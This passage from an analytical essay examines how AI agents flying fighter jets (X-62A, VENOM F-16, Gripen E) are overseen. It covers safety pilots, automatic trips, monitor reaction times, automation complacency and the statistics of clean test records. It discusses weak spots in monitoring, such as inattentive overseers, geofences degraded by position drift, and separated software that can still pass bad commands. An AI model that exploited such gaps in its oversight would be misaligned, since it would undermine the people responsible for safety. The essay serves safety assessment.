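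A safety pilot can also respond to a hazard that nobody anticipated. An automatic trip needs a variable, a sensor and a limit, so it can't react to a flock of birds, an odd vibration or an opponent who sounds confused on the radio unless engineers planned for them. A pilot can stop the test for any of these without working out which limit the aircraft might exceed, but has to notice the hazard in time to act.

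### In the loop, on the loop and absent

A person is *in the loop* if the system can't act without that person's approval, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself but the person can stop it, and *absent* if nobody can intervene, at least for a while. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a 2019 paper on autonomy in nuclear forces, calls the second arrangement supervised autonomy and the third full autonomy.

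The X-62A's safety pilots were "on the loop", meaning that they monitored the agent without approving each command. An agent that sends 10 or 50 commands a second can't wait for someone to approve each one. Singletary and colleagues describe the pilot in the Guardrails tests as "in the loop", but they mean that the pilot supplied the commands and the software corrected them, the reverse of the roles on the X-62A.

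Requiring a person's approval adds little protection if that person has no independent way to check what the machine reports. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes two incidents in which Patriot air-defence crews had the final decision on whether to fire but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

A person can be on the loop without being on board. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a small two-seat aeroplane that flew with either a safety pilot or a remote pilot, both of whom could take manual control. To be on the loop, the person must be able to act before recovery becomes impossible, and whether they can depends on the hazard. A pilot may be on the loop for a slow descent but effectively absent for a head-on collision.

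### How much time a pilot has

To prevent an accident, a safety pilot has to notice that something is wrong, understand where it is leading, decide to intervene and act. The aircraft then has to respond. If t₁ to t₄ are the times for the four human steps and t_r is the time the aircraft needs to recover, the pilot can prevent the accident only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t_r < T,

where T is the time left when the first sign of trouble appears.

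Kohler reports that the jets in the ACE dogfights "got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Suppose this means that they were 2,000 feet apart, on a collision course and closing at 1,200 miles an hour, or 1,760 feet per second. Then

T = 2,000 / 1,760 ≈ 1.14 seconds.

An aircraft turning at 9 g moves about 50 feet sideways in the first 0.59 seconds, which is barely enough to miss another fighter. No monitor can be relied on to notice, understand, decide and act in the remaining 0.55 seconds, which must also include the time the jet takes to leave the experimental controls and roll into the turn.

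The training rules require passing 500 feet apart, which takes much longer. The first four times below are rough assumptions for an alert pilot. The third assumes the jet takes about as long to settle after the pilot disengages the agent as it does after an automatic trip.

| Step | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger and understand it | 1.0 s | 1,760 ft |
| Decide and press the switch | 0.5 s | 880 ft |
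| Jet settles under its normal controls | 1.0 s | 1,760 ft |
| Roll into the turn | 0.5 s | 880 ft |
| Turn at 9 g to clear the other jet by 500 feet | 1.9 s | 3,270 ft |
| **Total** | **4.9 s** | **8,550 ft** |

Halving all four assumed times still gives a total of about 5,900 feet, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. The pilot of the crewed F-16 has no agent to disengage, which saves a second, but would still need to start reacting at about 6,800 feet.

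The jets' actual paths change these figures a great deal. If the jets are 2,000 feet apart but their tracks are parallel and 1,000 feet apart, they will pass safely in about a second even if neither maneuvers. If both suddenly turned inwards at 9 g, each could move less than 190 feet sideways in 1.14 seconds, so they could not collide on that pass.

Kohler's figures may describe a pass of this kind. If 2,000 feet was the smallest distance between the aircraft, the gap was no longer shrinking at that point, and 1,200 miles an hour was the speed at which they passed each other. The pilots would then have had a much larger margin than the head-on calculation suggests.

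During a test, the jets need a safe predicted miss distance while they are still thousands of feet apart, and the safety pilot has to intervene as soon as the predicted distance becomes unsafe. This is hard because the pilot can't see what the policy is about to do. At 8,500 feet, a policy that will turn away in two seconds may look exactly like one that won't turn at all, so a pilot who intervenes early enough to be safe will also stop many good attacks.

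Criteria set in advance help the safety pilot because they leave little to decide in flight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies whose agents flew the X-62A, mentions strict "knock-it-off" criteria, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. If that is measured above sea level, a jet at that altitude over the runway at Edwards would still have about 7,700 feet below it. If it were descending at 400 feet per second and recovered at 3 g, the pilot would have about 17 seconds before the recovery had to begin, and a person can monitor very well with that much time.

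The order of the tests helped too. Kohler reports that the ACE team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks, so the pilots could learn how the agents behaved before they had to judge them at high closing speeds.

### When the monitor stops watching

All these calculations assume that the pilot is paying attention. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

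The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at around 45 miles an hour. Its sensors detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions, so it never predicted the pedestrian's path correctly.

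About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. It would also not brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer prevent. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, which left emergency braking to the operator.

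The operator looked down about six seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and looked up about one second before impact. She began steering 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

An operator who waited for the software to recognise the emergency would have had about a tenth of a second to react. The software did so 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour and was about 77 feet from the pedestrian. The car needed about 70 feet to stop under the maximum braking that police measured at the site. The operator could prevent the crash only by watching the road independently of the software, and the design did not allow for lapses in attention.

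The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Earlier in the same trip, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving a policy can make its human monitor less reliable.

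Uber had also weakened the monitoring. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, who had to both watch the road and enter notes on a tablet. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in the car, left the factory emergency braking on and installed a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

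The X-62A's safety pilots worked in much better conditions. They flew planned manoeuvres with agents they expected to make mistakes, and automatic trips backed them up. Complacency is probably a small risk on such short test flights, but it would be a larger one for an operational pilot who had flown with a dependable agent for hundreds of hours and had other work to do.

Javorsek, who had managed ACE, still wanted more flying with a person on the loop. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), he pointed out that self-driving car companies had used thousands of vehicles with human supervisors over 20 years, while air combat had one test aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He proposed turning crewed squadrons into test assets and measuring progress in hours per disengagement.

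More supervised flying would provide evidence that a single test jet can't. But the proposed measure, the rate of disengagements, depends on the safety pilot as well as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once every 10 hours. A pilot who catches 90% of the mistakes will disengage it about every 11 hours, while one who catches only 10% will disengage it every 100 hours, so the same agent will look nine times better with the worse monitor. Javorsek's slides do say that distance alone is not enough and that the operator has to be engaged. A squadron would therefore need to measure its pilots' attention as well as their disengagements.

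### How ACE measured trust

The ACE programme had been trying to measure how far pilots would leave the flying to an agent, because its long-term aim was for a pilot to manage the wider battle while the agent flew the dogfight. That pilot's role would differ from that of a safety pilot, whose only job is to watch.

The main experiments used L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a test pilot sat in the back seat wearing sensors while another pilot acted as the AI and flew the combat manoeuvres. Researchers could therefore study pilots in real flight before a learned policy could safely control the aircraft, but the pilots they studied were reacting to a human's flying.

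Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots who carried out a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight, across nine live-flight scenarios. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and task performance. They compared conventional trust ratings with three possible signs of trust: how the pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working. They left it to later work to determine whether the trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

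In another live-flight study, *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024), six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriately an agent behaved in dogfights. A human pilot flew the aircraft under the agent's direction. The ratings varied with the opponent's difficulty, which suggests that a pilot's opinion of an agent in easy fights may not carry over to hard ones.

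These samples are small. Even if all nine of Highland's pilots had caught a particular kind of dangerous mistake, up to about 28% of similar pilots might still miss it, at 95% confidence.

Trust ratings may also be a weak standard for checking the other measures. In a study of Army aviators, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that self-reported trust was not enough to predict how the aviators used automation. Higher mental workload made them more likely to comply with it. A busy pilot may therefore stop checking an agent because of overload rather than trust.

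### Trust and warranted trust

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) says that ACE aims to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft. More trust is an improvement only if it is *warranted*, meaning that it matches the evidence about how reliable the agent is.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives a way to express the difference. Taylor worked for SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's trust research. Let P_auto be the probability that the agent does a task successfully, P_man the probability that the pilot would, and P_trust the pilot's estimate of P_auto. Over-trust then means

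P_trust > P_man > P_auto.

For example, a pilot may believe that an agent will fly a pass safely 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90% and the pilot would manage 95%. Because of this over-trust, the pilot lets the agent fly even though taking over would be safer. A pilot who under-trusts an agent takes over when the agent would have done better.

This definition works for deciding who should fly, but it misses a danger in monitoring. Suppose the agent succeeds in 99.9% of passes, the pilot would succeed in 99%, and the pilot believes the agent succeeds in 99.999%. Letting the agent fly is the right choice, so by this definition the pilot does not over-trust it. But the agent will fail about once in 1,000 passes, and a pilot who expects one failure in 100,000 may not be watching when it happens.

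SoarTech tested displays meant to match pilots' trust to the agent's reliability. Taylor notes that a good display must sometimes reduce the pilot's trust in the system. One display showed whether the agent classed its own position as attacking, defending or neutral, and pilots found it useful. Another gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, which was hard to compute reliably. A third was meant to show the direction and force of the next turn, which would help a monitor anticipate the agent's actions, but it was not fully working when pilots evaluated it.

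Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and other tasks. ACE partly funded the work. The system raised trust and task performance and reduced mental workload during live combat manoeuvres. The lower workload is a benefit, but the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the rise in trust can't show that pilots had become better at judging a learned policy. A more direct test would have the agent make dangerous mistakes without warning and time how long pilots take to disengage it.

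### The Air Force Secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A while agents controlled it. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, report that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot in the back seat touched the controls during the flight. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft, and Task & Purpose reports manoeuvres of up to 5 g. The official account mentions only a "simulated threat", which may have been the crewed aircraft.

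The flight was a public display of confidence, probably a sincere one, since the Air Force would hardly have put its civilian head in an aircraft its own test pilots considered dangerous. But the pilots' judgement rested on evidence they already had, and one more flight without a failure added very little to that evidence.

Kendall's confidence, like the "low risk" rating of the test flights, could also rest on the safety trips and the safety pilot rather than on the policy. Kendall, a 75-year-old former Army officer, could not monitor the flight as well as the second test pilot who could otherwise have sat in the front seat.

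## What the flights showed, and how much can be inferred

By the time Kendall flew in the X-62A, agents had been flying it on and off for 17 months. Officials said that during those flights the agents broke no training rules and the safety pilots never had to switch one off during a dogfight. How strongly this suggests that the agents were safe depends on how many fights there were, what else was protecting the aircraft and how often the agents changed.

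### The flights of December 2022

Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes the 12 flights in December 2022, the first in which AI agents controlled the X-62A. ACE's agents dogfought simulated aircraft flown by other AI agents, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Both sets of agents stayed within the boundaries of the real airspace.

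DARPA names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL as the developers of ACE's agents. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021.

According to Aerospace Testing International, an AI flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours that month. The article describes this as a single flight, but it must be the total for the tests. That averages about 1.4 hours per flight, roughly the length of an entire F-16 training sortie, so the total may include time when the pilots flew the aircraft to and from the test area.

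### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

The whole campaign is usually counted as 21 flights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) counts 21 between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 came before the dogfights. It is also unclear how many of the 12 flights in December count towards the 21, since ACE shared them with another programme.

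The dogfights took place over a couple of weeks in September 2023, according to Breaking Defense. The X-62A flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. Some fights began with one aircraft already at a disadvantage. By the official account, the jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they flew at Mach 2, much faster than jets fly in dogfights. The magazine probably misreported the combined speed of two jets flying at about 600 miles an hour each.

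TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in DARPA's video about the campaign as saying that "there were no violations of the training rules". This is a big change from AlphaDogfight, where the winning agent's main tactic broke those rules.

At least some of this improvement came from changes to the training. Hefron told reporters that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the teams added them before the live flights. Shield AI says that on early test flights, pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limited closing speed according to range, and the engineers added it to the training.

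If that limit was proportional to range, it resembled the barrier condition in a safety filter, but training made the policy more likely to respect the limit without guaranteeing that it would. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests.

In the official statement, Kohler said that "during the dogfights" no safety pilot ever needed to use the safety switch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports Hefron as saying that pilots also never had to take control from the AI in the run-up to the dogfights. Aerospace America says the same of every flight. These broader claims may well be true, but they are reporters' paraphrases, so the official wording is the safer basis for a calculation.

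### What officials have not released

Officials have not said how often the agents won. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the results were classified, and Breaking Defense reported that the reason given was "national security". Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said only that the agents "performed well in general".

Kendall had been less guarded in December 2023, when he told a defence forum that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". DefenseScoop's quotation doesn't make clear whether he meant the live fights or the simulations, in which Hefron says the AI consistently beat human pilots. Kendall attributed the wins to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI. The microsecond figure is very doubtful, since the AlphaDogfight agents described earlier issued 10 to 50 commands a second,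 or one every 20 to 100 milliseconds. If the X-62A's agents worked at a similar rate, they could react several times faster than a pilot, but not the hundreds of thousands of times faster that Kendall's figures imply.

Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. To show a rate that high with 95% confidence, an agent would have to win about 3,000 fights in a row, so the 99.9% figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

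The win rate has some bearing on safety, because an agent could avoid violations by flying timidly and losing. A high win rate without violations would show that the agents could follow the rules while fighting hard.

The number of automatic safety trips would be more useful still, but no public account of the flights includes it. Gray described a trip as "disconcerting", which suggests that safety pilots had experienced them, but it doesn't show whether a learned agent had caused any. There are also no public figures for how many dogfights took place, how long each lasted, how close the aircraft came in each one or how many versions of each agent flew.

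Testing has continued since then. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI systems as "routinely" flying mock dogfights within visual range, so there are probably far more test records than have been published.

### The 2026 intercepts

In the 2023 dogfights, the opponent sent the agents data about itself, a fact the Air Force disclosed only later, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*.

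A test called Have Heat, which Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates to April 2026, removed some of that help. To intercept a T-38, the agent used data from the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. Kohler, who is also the test wing's chief spokesman, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that people had locked onto the target in earlier tests while the AI flew, but this time the AI did both.

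Using an infrared sensor is harder than receiving the other aircraft's position, partly because a passive sensor measures direction much better than distance. A jet can estimate distance by moving sideways and measuring how much the target's direction changes. If the jet moves 1,000 feet and the direction to a stationary target changes by 1 degree, the target is about 57,000 feet away. An error of 0.1 degrees in that measurement would put the estimate anywhere from 52,000 to 64,000 feet, and a moving target makes the problem harder.

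Lockheed Martin reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Ron Fehlen, who runs Skunk Works, said the tests showed that the AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. Judging reliability requires a failure rate, but the company does not say how many intercepts were attempted. If there were 27 attempts, all successful, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10.5% of such intercepts fail. With 30 attempts, three would have failed, a rate of 10%.

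Even the first figure assumes that the intercepts were independent. Those on the same flight probably shared weather, sensor settings and a version of the agent, so if one succeeded, the others were more likely to succeed too. In the extreme case, where all the intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 31%. The actual degree of dependence was probably somewhere between these two cases.

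The intercepts also differed from a dogfight because the agent had to find a target and get into position rather than fight at close range. No public account describes how hard the T-38 tried to escape. Have Heat therefore adds evidence about sensing, but little about whether an agent can keep a safe distance in a dogfight when its opponent's position is uncertain.

### From no disengagement to a failure rate

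If 21 independent flights all finished without a disengagement, the formula for a clean record would put the 95% upper limit on the disengagement rate at about 13% per flight. The true rate could be far below that limit, even one in a million, but 21 clean flights are too few to distinguish that from one in twenty.

The number 21 is only illustrative here, because the official statement about disengagements covers the dogfights and not the whole campaign. The right number for the calculation is the number of dogfights, which is not public. The limit depends heavily on it:

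| Dogfights without a disengagement | 95% upper limit on the rate per dogfight |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

If all 21 flights lasted about 1.4 hours, like those in December, they total about 30 hours. Showing a rate below one event per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without an event, or 10,000 times as much flying. ACE reportedly cost tens of millions of dollars, so nobody is going to establish such a rate by repeating these tests.

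*Flying* concluded from the clean record on training rules that the AI "flew just as safely as a human pilot", but the article gives no violation rate for human pilots. If they broke a rule in one dogfight out of 50, they would get through 20 fights without a violation 67% of the time. An agent that broke the rules five times as often would still do so 12% of the time. A clean record is therefore some evidence that the AI is as safe as a human pilot, but it doesn't rule out a higher violation rate.

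Collisions are rarer still. Valpiani explained the danger of dogfighting by citing dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, but those large fleets have flown an enormous number of sorties. Even if the agents had been many times more likely to collide than human pilots, they would probably have flown for a few weeks without a collision.

The record does rule out very bad agents. If the statement about training rules covers all 21 flights, agents that broke a rule on half their flights would have had about a one in two million chance of a clean record. Before the flights, it was reasonable to fear that policies descended from AlphaDogfight would behave this badly near a real aircraft. The flights are good evidence that, with the other protections in place, the agents did not behave this badly.

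### Protections that were always on

A pilot's disengagement is a poor measure of how often an agent gets into trouble, because other protections may act first. Let r be the number of times per flight that an agent heads into danger, a the share of these that something else stops first, and c the share of the rest that the pilot catches. The expected number of disengagements per flight is

r × (1 − a) × c.

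Suppose an agent heads into danger twice per flight, the automatic trips stop 95% of these cases, and the pilot catches 90% of the rest. The pilot would then disengage the agent 0.09 times per flight on average. The agent would have about a 15% chance of completing 21 flights without the pilot disengaging it, despite heading into danger about 42 times. These figures are invented, but nobody outside the programme can rule out similar ones without knowing how many automatic trips occurred.

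The safety trips may also have helped keep the jets apart. TWZ describes them as including code to help avoid midair collisions, although the list of monitored variables in Hobbs and colleagues' paper contains nothing about other aircraft. If the trips didn't cover separation and the pilots didn't intervene, the agents must have kept their distance by themselves or with help from the opponent, who could also turn away.

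Counting disengagements can also miss safety problems. Shield AI's pilots thought the agent closed in too fast, which is the kind of problem a safety test should find. If Hefron was right that no pilot had to take control in the run-up, this problem would not have appeared in the count.

Measuring how close the agents came to each limit would provide far more evidence from the same flights. Suppose the closest distance in 50 passes averaged 3,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 300 feet. The 500-foot minimum would be more than eight standard deviations below the average. With a standard deviation of 1,000 feet, it would be only 2.5 standard deviations below, and if the distances were normally distributed, about one pass in 160 would be closer than 500 feet. Either set of 50 passes could easily include no violations. Extrapolating from these distances could still miss a different kind of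 failure, such as an agent that flies normally until it receives unusual data and then turns the wrong way.

### A changing agent and chosen conditions

The 13% limit also depends on treating the flights as repeated trials of the same agent, but the agents kept changing. Aerospace America reports that the team uploaded new software even while the X-62A was taxiing or airborne, and that DARPA swapped in different versions of the agents throughout the flights.

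Pooling the flights is still legitimate for one purpose. If flight i has its own chance of failure pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of all 21, then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₁) ≤ (1 − p̄)²¹.

If the flights were independent, a clean record therefore still gives 95% confidence that the *average* chance of failure was below about 13%, however much the agents differed. The limit for any one agent is much weaker. If four developers had shared the 21 flights about equally, each would have had about five, and the limit for each developer's agents would be about 45%. The calculation alone gives no limit for a new version that has never flown.

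The test conditions raise a similar problem. Search lists real sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A's flights lacked. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of fights with good data about its opponent and in 30% when the data drops out. If the data never drops out in testing, the agent has an 81% chance of completing 21 fights without a failure. If the data later drops out in one fight in ten, the overall failure rate will be about 4%, four times the rate in the tests.

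Air combat is a demanding test of manoeuvring, since few aircraft have to turn as hard or react as quickly. ACE's leaders could therefore reply that they chose difficult conditions. Valpiani called air combat the most stressing "challenge case" for an AI because it is so dynamic, and Gray said that every lesson applies to any task an autonomous system might perform. But an agent that receives its opponent's exact position has an easier perception task than a delivery drone looking for power lines, and the difficulty of the manoeuvring doesn't make up for that help.

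### What the tests were meant to show

These objections would be decisive against a claim that the flights proved a policy safe enough to fly without protection, but the team's own statements were mostly more modest. In an update on ACE quoted by DefenseScoop, the Defense Department said that the team developed its methods for training and testing compliance "in advance of formal verification methods". Valpiani said in DARPA's video that no civil or military pathway existed to certify learned agents for systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely. Hefron told Breaking Defense that asking who won missed the nuance of the testing.

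The team's main claim was that people could test learned agents in a real dogfight without putting the aircraft at unacceptable risk. The X-62A was built for this kind of work. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, called the part that accepts the agents' commands a "sandbox for autonomy". The speaker who reported the clean record on training rules also said that the jet's safety features had let the team take "elevated technical risks" with the agents. These protections were part of what the team was testing, so the fact that they were always on does not weaken its main claim.

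The reply succeeds for the claim that such flights are possible, because one well-documented campaign is enough to show that. Nobody had made such flights with a full-sized fighter before December 2022. The campaign also showed that the agents, the aircraft and the people could work together well enough to complete planned fights and change software from one fight to the next.

The flights provide less support for the claim that the whole system is safe, because that is also a claim about a rate. Suppose the complete system, including its safety trips and pilots, lost an aircraft on average once every 1,000 hours, which would be a terrible record. It would still have a 97% chance of flying 30 hours without a loss. The Air Current reports that Gray rated every test "low risk". That rating can't rest on the outcome of these flights, only on the much longer record of the safety trips.

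Some public statements went further. Kohler's article says that the X-62A was used to "successfully prove" that AI can be used safely in aerospace, and calls the flights a foundation for safer and more reliable commercial and military systems. The first claim is true of the X-62A with its trips engaged and a test pilot watching. Extending it to other aircraft requires evidence that their protections are as good as the X-62A's, or that their policies are safe without them.

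## Aircraft without the test jet's protections

Four things protected the X-62A while a learned policy flew it: automatic limits stricter than the aircraft's own, a trusted flight control system underneath the agent, a safety pilot, and planned tests in known airspace. All four belong to the aircraft and the test team, so they do not transfer with the policy to another aircraft. Since 2025, three programmes have flown AI agents on other combat aircraft, and each has replaced these protections differently.

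| Protection | VENOM F-16 | Gripen E with Centaur | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored limits | None published for AI flight | None published | Part of the maker's flight software, values not published |
| Trusted controller underneath | The F-16's own, unchanged | The Gripen's flight-critical software | New software written for each drone |
| Person who can take over | Pilot on board | Pilot on board | Operator using a data link |
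| Airspace | Test flights from Eglin Air Force Base | Over the Baltic, not tied to a test range | Secluded desert airspace for missile tests |

The rough risk calculation for the X-62A used invented failure rates for the safety trip and the pilot, and gave one lost aircraft in 100,000 flights. Without the pilot, the same policy and trip would lose one aircraft in 1,000 flights. The engineers would then have to make the trip a hundred times more reliable or accept more crashes.

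### Learned flying and learned tactics

How much protection an aircraft needs depends on what the agent commands. Search describes three possibilities. An agent could move the control surfaces directly, though Search calls this unlikely to succeed. It could use the stick, rudder and throttle, as ACE's agents did. Or it could make higher-level choices, such as which target to deal with first, and leave the flying to conventional software.

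The last arrangement is much easier to bound physically. Suppose an agent can only request an altitude, and a conventional autopilot then flies to it. If engineers have shown that the autopilot always stays within 200 feet of the altitude it is flying to, and never drops more than 200 feet below it when levelling off, they can put a one-line check between the two:

altitude sent to the autopilot = max(altitude requested, 5,200 feet).

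The aircraft then stays above 5,000 feet whatever the agent requests. The proof covers only the check and the autopilot, which people wrote by hand and can test against requirements in the usual way. If the agent moved the controls directly, the engineers would instead need a monitor that continually predicts whether the aircraft can still pull up.

Flying through the autopilot limits the aircraft's performance to what the autopilot can do. That would be a serious handicap in a gunfight, where a one-degree difference in aim decides the result. It matters less beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles from tens of miles away.

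But the altitude check doesn't prevent bad decisions. Suppose the radar shows four aircraft, one of them friendly, and the agent chooses to intercept the friendly one. It can fly the whole intercept above the floor, inside the geofence and at 2 g. A barrier function doesn't prevent this, because it depends on things the computer can measure, such as height and speed, and the computer's mistake is about who is flying the other aircraft. An agent that turns for home and leaves a teammate facing two opponents can also stay within every limit.

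Engineers can limit what the agent may do. For example, they can stop it from releasing a weapon, or let it pursue only aircraft that a person has selected. These rules are worth having, but they don't ensure that the agent chooses well among the actions they allow, and the person's selection is only as reliable as the identification it is based on.

### VENOM

The VENOM F-16s are the closest to the X-62A. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 to check that the new equipment worked, and that an agent took control about a month later. This was two years after the modifications began, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026).

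The equipment, called the VENOM Autonomy Kit, connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot selects human or AI control with a switch. James Valpiani, who had moved from the Test Pilot School to DARPA, said the team had automated the controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". If so, the long record of the F-16's flight control system still counts as evidence, just as the X-62A's record did when its engineers left the safety trips unchanged. The kit and its switch have no such record, so they need their own evidence, above all that the switch returns control to the pilot even when the agent's computer has crashed.

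DARPA has not described a monitor that automatically disengages the agent, and its announcement gives no limits on speed, altitude or load factor for AI flight. Such a monitor may well exist. If it doesn't, the aircraft relies on the pilot's attention and the F-16's normal limits, which were set for a person flying the aircraft. A pilot about to pull 9 g knows it is coming and tenses against it. A pilot watching an agent may get no warning, and could pass out just when somebody needs to take over. A lower load limit for AI flight, such as the one Guardrails enforced on the X-62A, would deal with this.

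Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic pull-up system, works the same way whoever is flying, so it would be a valuable backup here. The announcement doesn't mention whether it stays on under AI control.

The VENOM aircraft also lack some of the clean data available on the X-62A. DARPA will use them for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is aimed at combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. According to Search, the agent is intended to build its picture of the fight from operational sensors. These sensors differ between versions of the F-16, so an agent tested with one set may behave differently with another.

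Position data matters even more, because geofences depend on it. Search notes that an enemy may jam satellite positioning. The aircraft must then work out its position from its own measured movements, with an error that can grow by 0.8 nautical miles an hour (about 80 feet a minute) or more. At that rate, after six minutes the error is roughly 500 feet, the minimum separation in the training rules, and after half an hour it is more than 2,400 feet. A geofence would need at least that much extra buffer. Two aircraft that estimate their positions this way can't rely on the estimates to stay 500 feet apart, so they need a sensor that measures the distance between them.

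Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war. AIR is supposed to address them. The first VENOM flights had the easier goal of showing that a standard F-16 can host an agent at all.

### The Gripen E and Centaur

A year earlier, Sweden had flown an AI agent in a frontline fighter, the Gripen E. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew in the aircraft three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 as part of a programme called Project Beyond. Centaur was given control of the aircraft, manoeuvred in a fight beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

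Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* adds that the opponent was another Gripen with a human pilot, that Centaur used data from the aircraft's own sensors, and that a safety pilot was on board. It also reports that Centaur issued "fire commands", whereas Saab's release says it cued the pilot. The difference matters because in Saab's version a person still decides whether to shoot. Saab's version is more reliable, since Saab built the aircraft.

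Saab put Centaur in a Gripen E without giving it a separate computer. Johan Segertoft, who runs the Gripen business, told Janes that the company was putting the software "into the heart of the Gripen", in "the actual Gripen E, not a test aircraft". The agent therefore apparently shares computers with the software that keeps the aircraft flying. Saab's "split avionics" design makes this acceptable by separating flight-critical functions from mission-critical ones.

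Separation of this kind usually works by giving each program its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so a tactical program that crashes or gets stuck in a loop can't overwrite the flight controls' data or use up their time. Engineers prove this once for the platform and can then replace the tactical program without retesting the flight controls. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports the same of Centaur, and adds that integration began in March 2025, less than three months before the first flight.

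Segertoft illustrated the standard for flight-critical software in EDR Magazine's *Flexibility*. The software must run day and night for 1,000 years, or about 8.8 million hours, with only one error, and that error must not cause a catastrophe. By the formula for a clean record, demonstrating that rate for a learned agent would take 26 million hours of flying without an error. Three flights without a failure leave a 95% upper limit of 63% on the chance of a failure per flight. The separation is valuable because Centaur then doesn't have to meet the flight-critical standard.

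It protects against only one kind of fault, though. A program in its own compartment can still send a well-formed but bad command, such as a descent towards the sea, and something on the flight-critical side has to reject it. Neither company has published which commands Centaur could send or what limits applied to them. Centaur probably sent manoeuvre commands that the Gripen's own flight control system carried out, which would make the altitude check described earlier possible.

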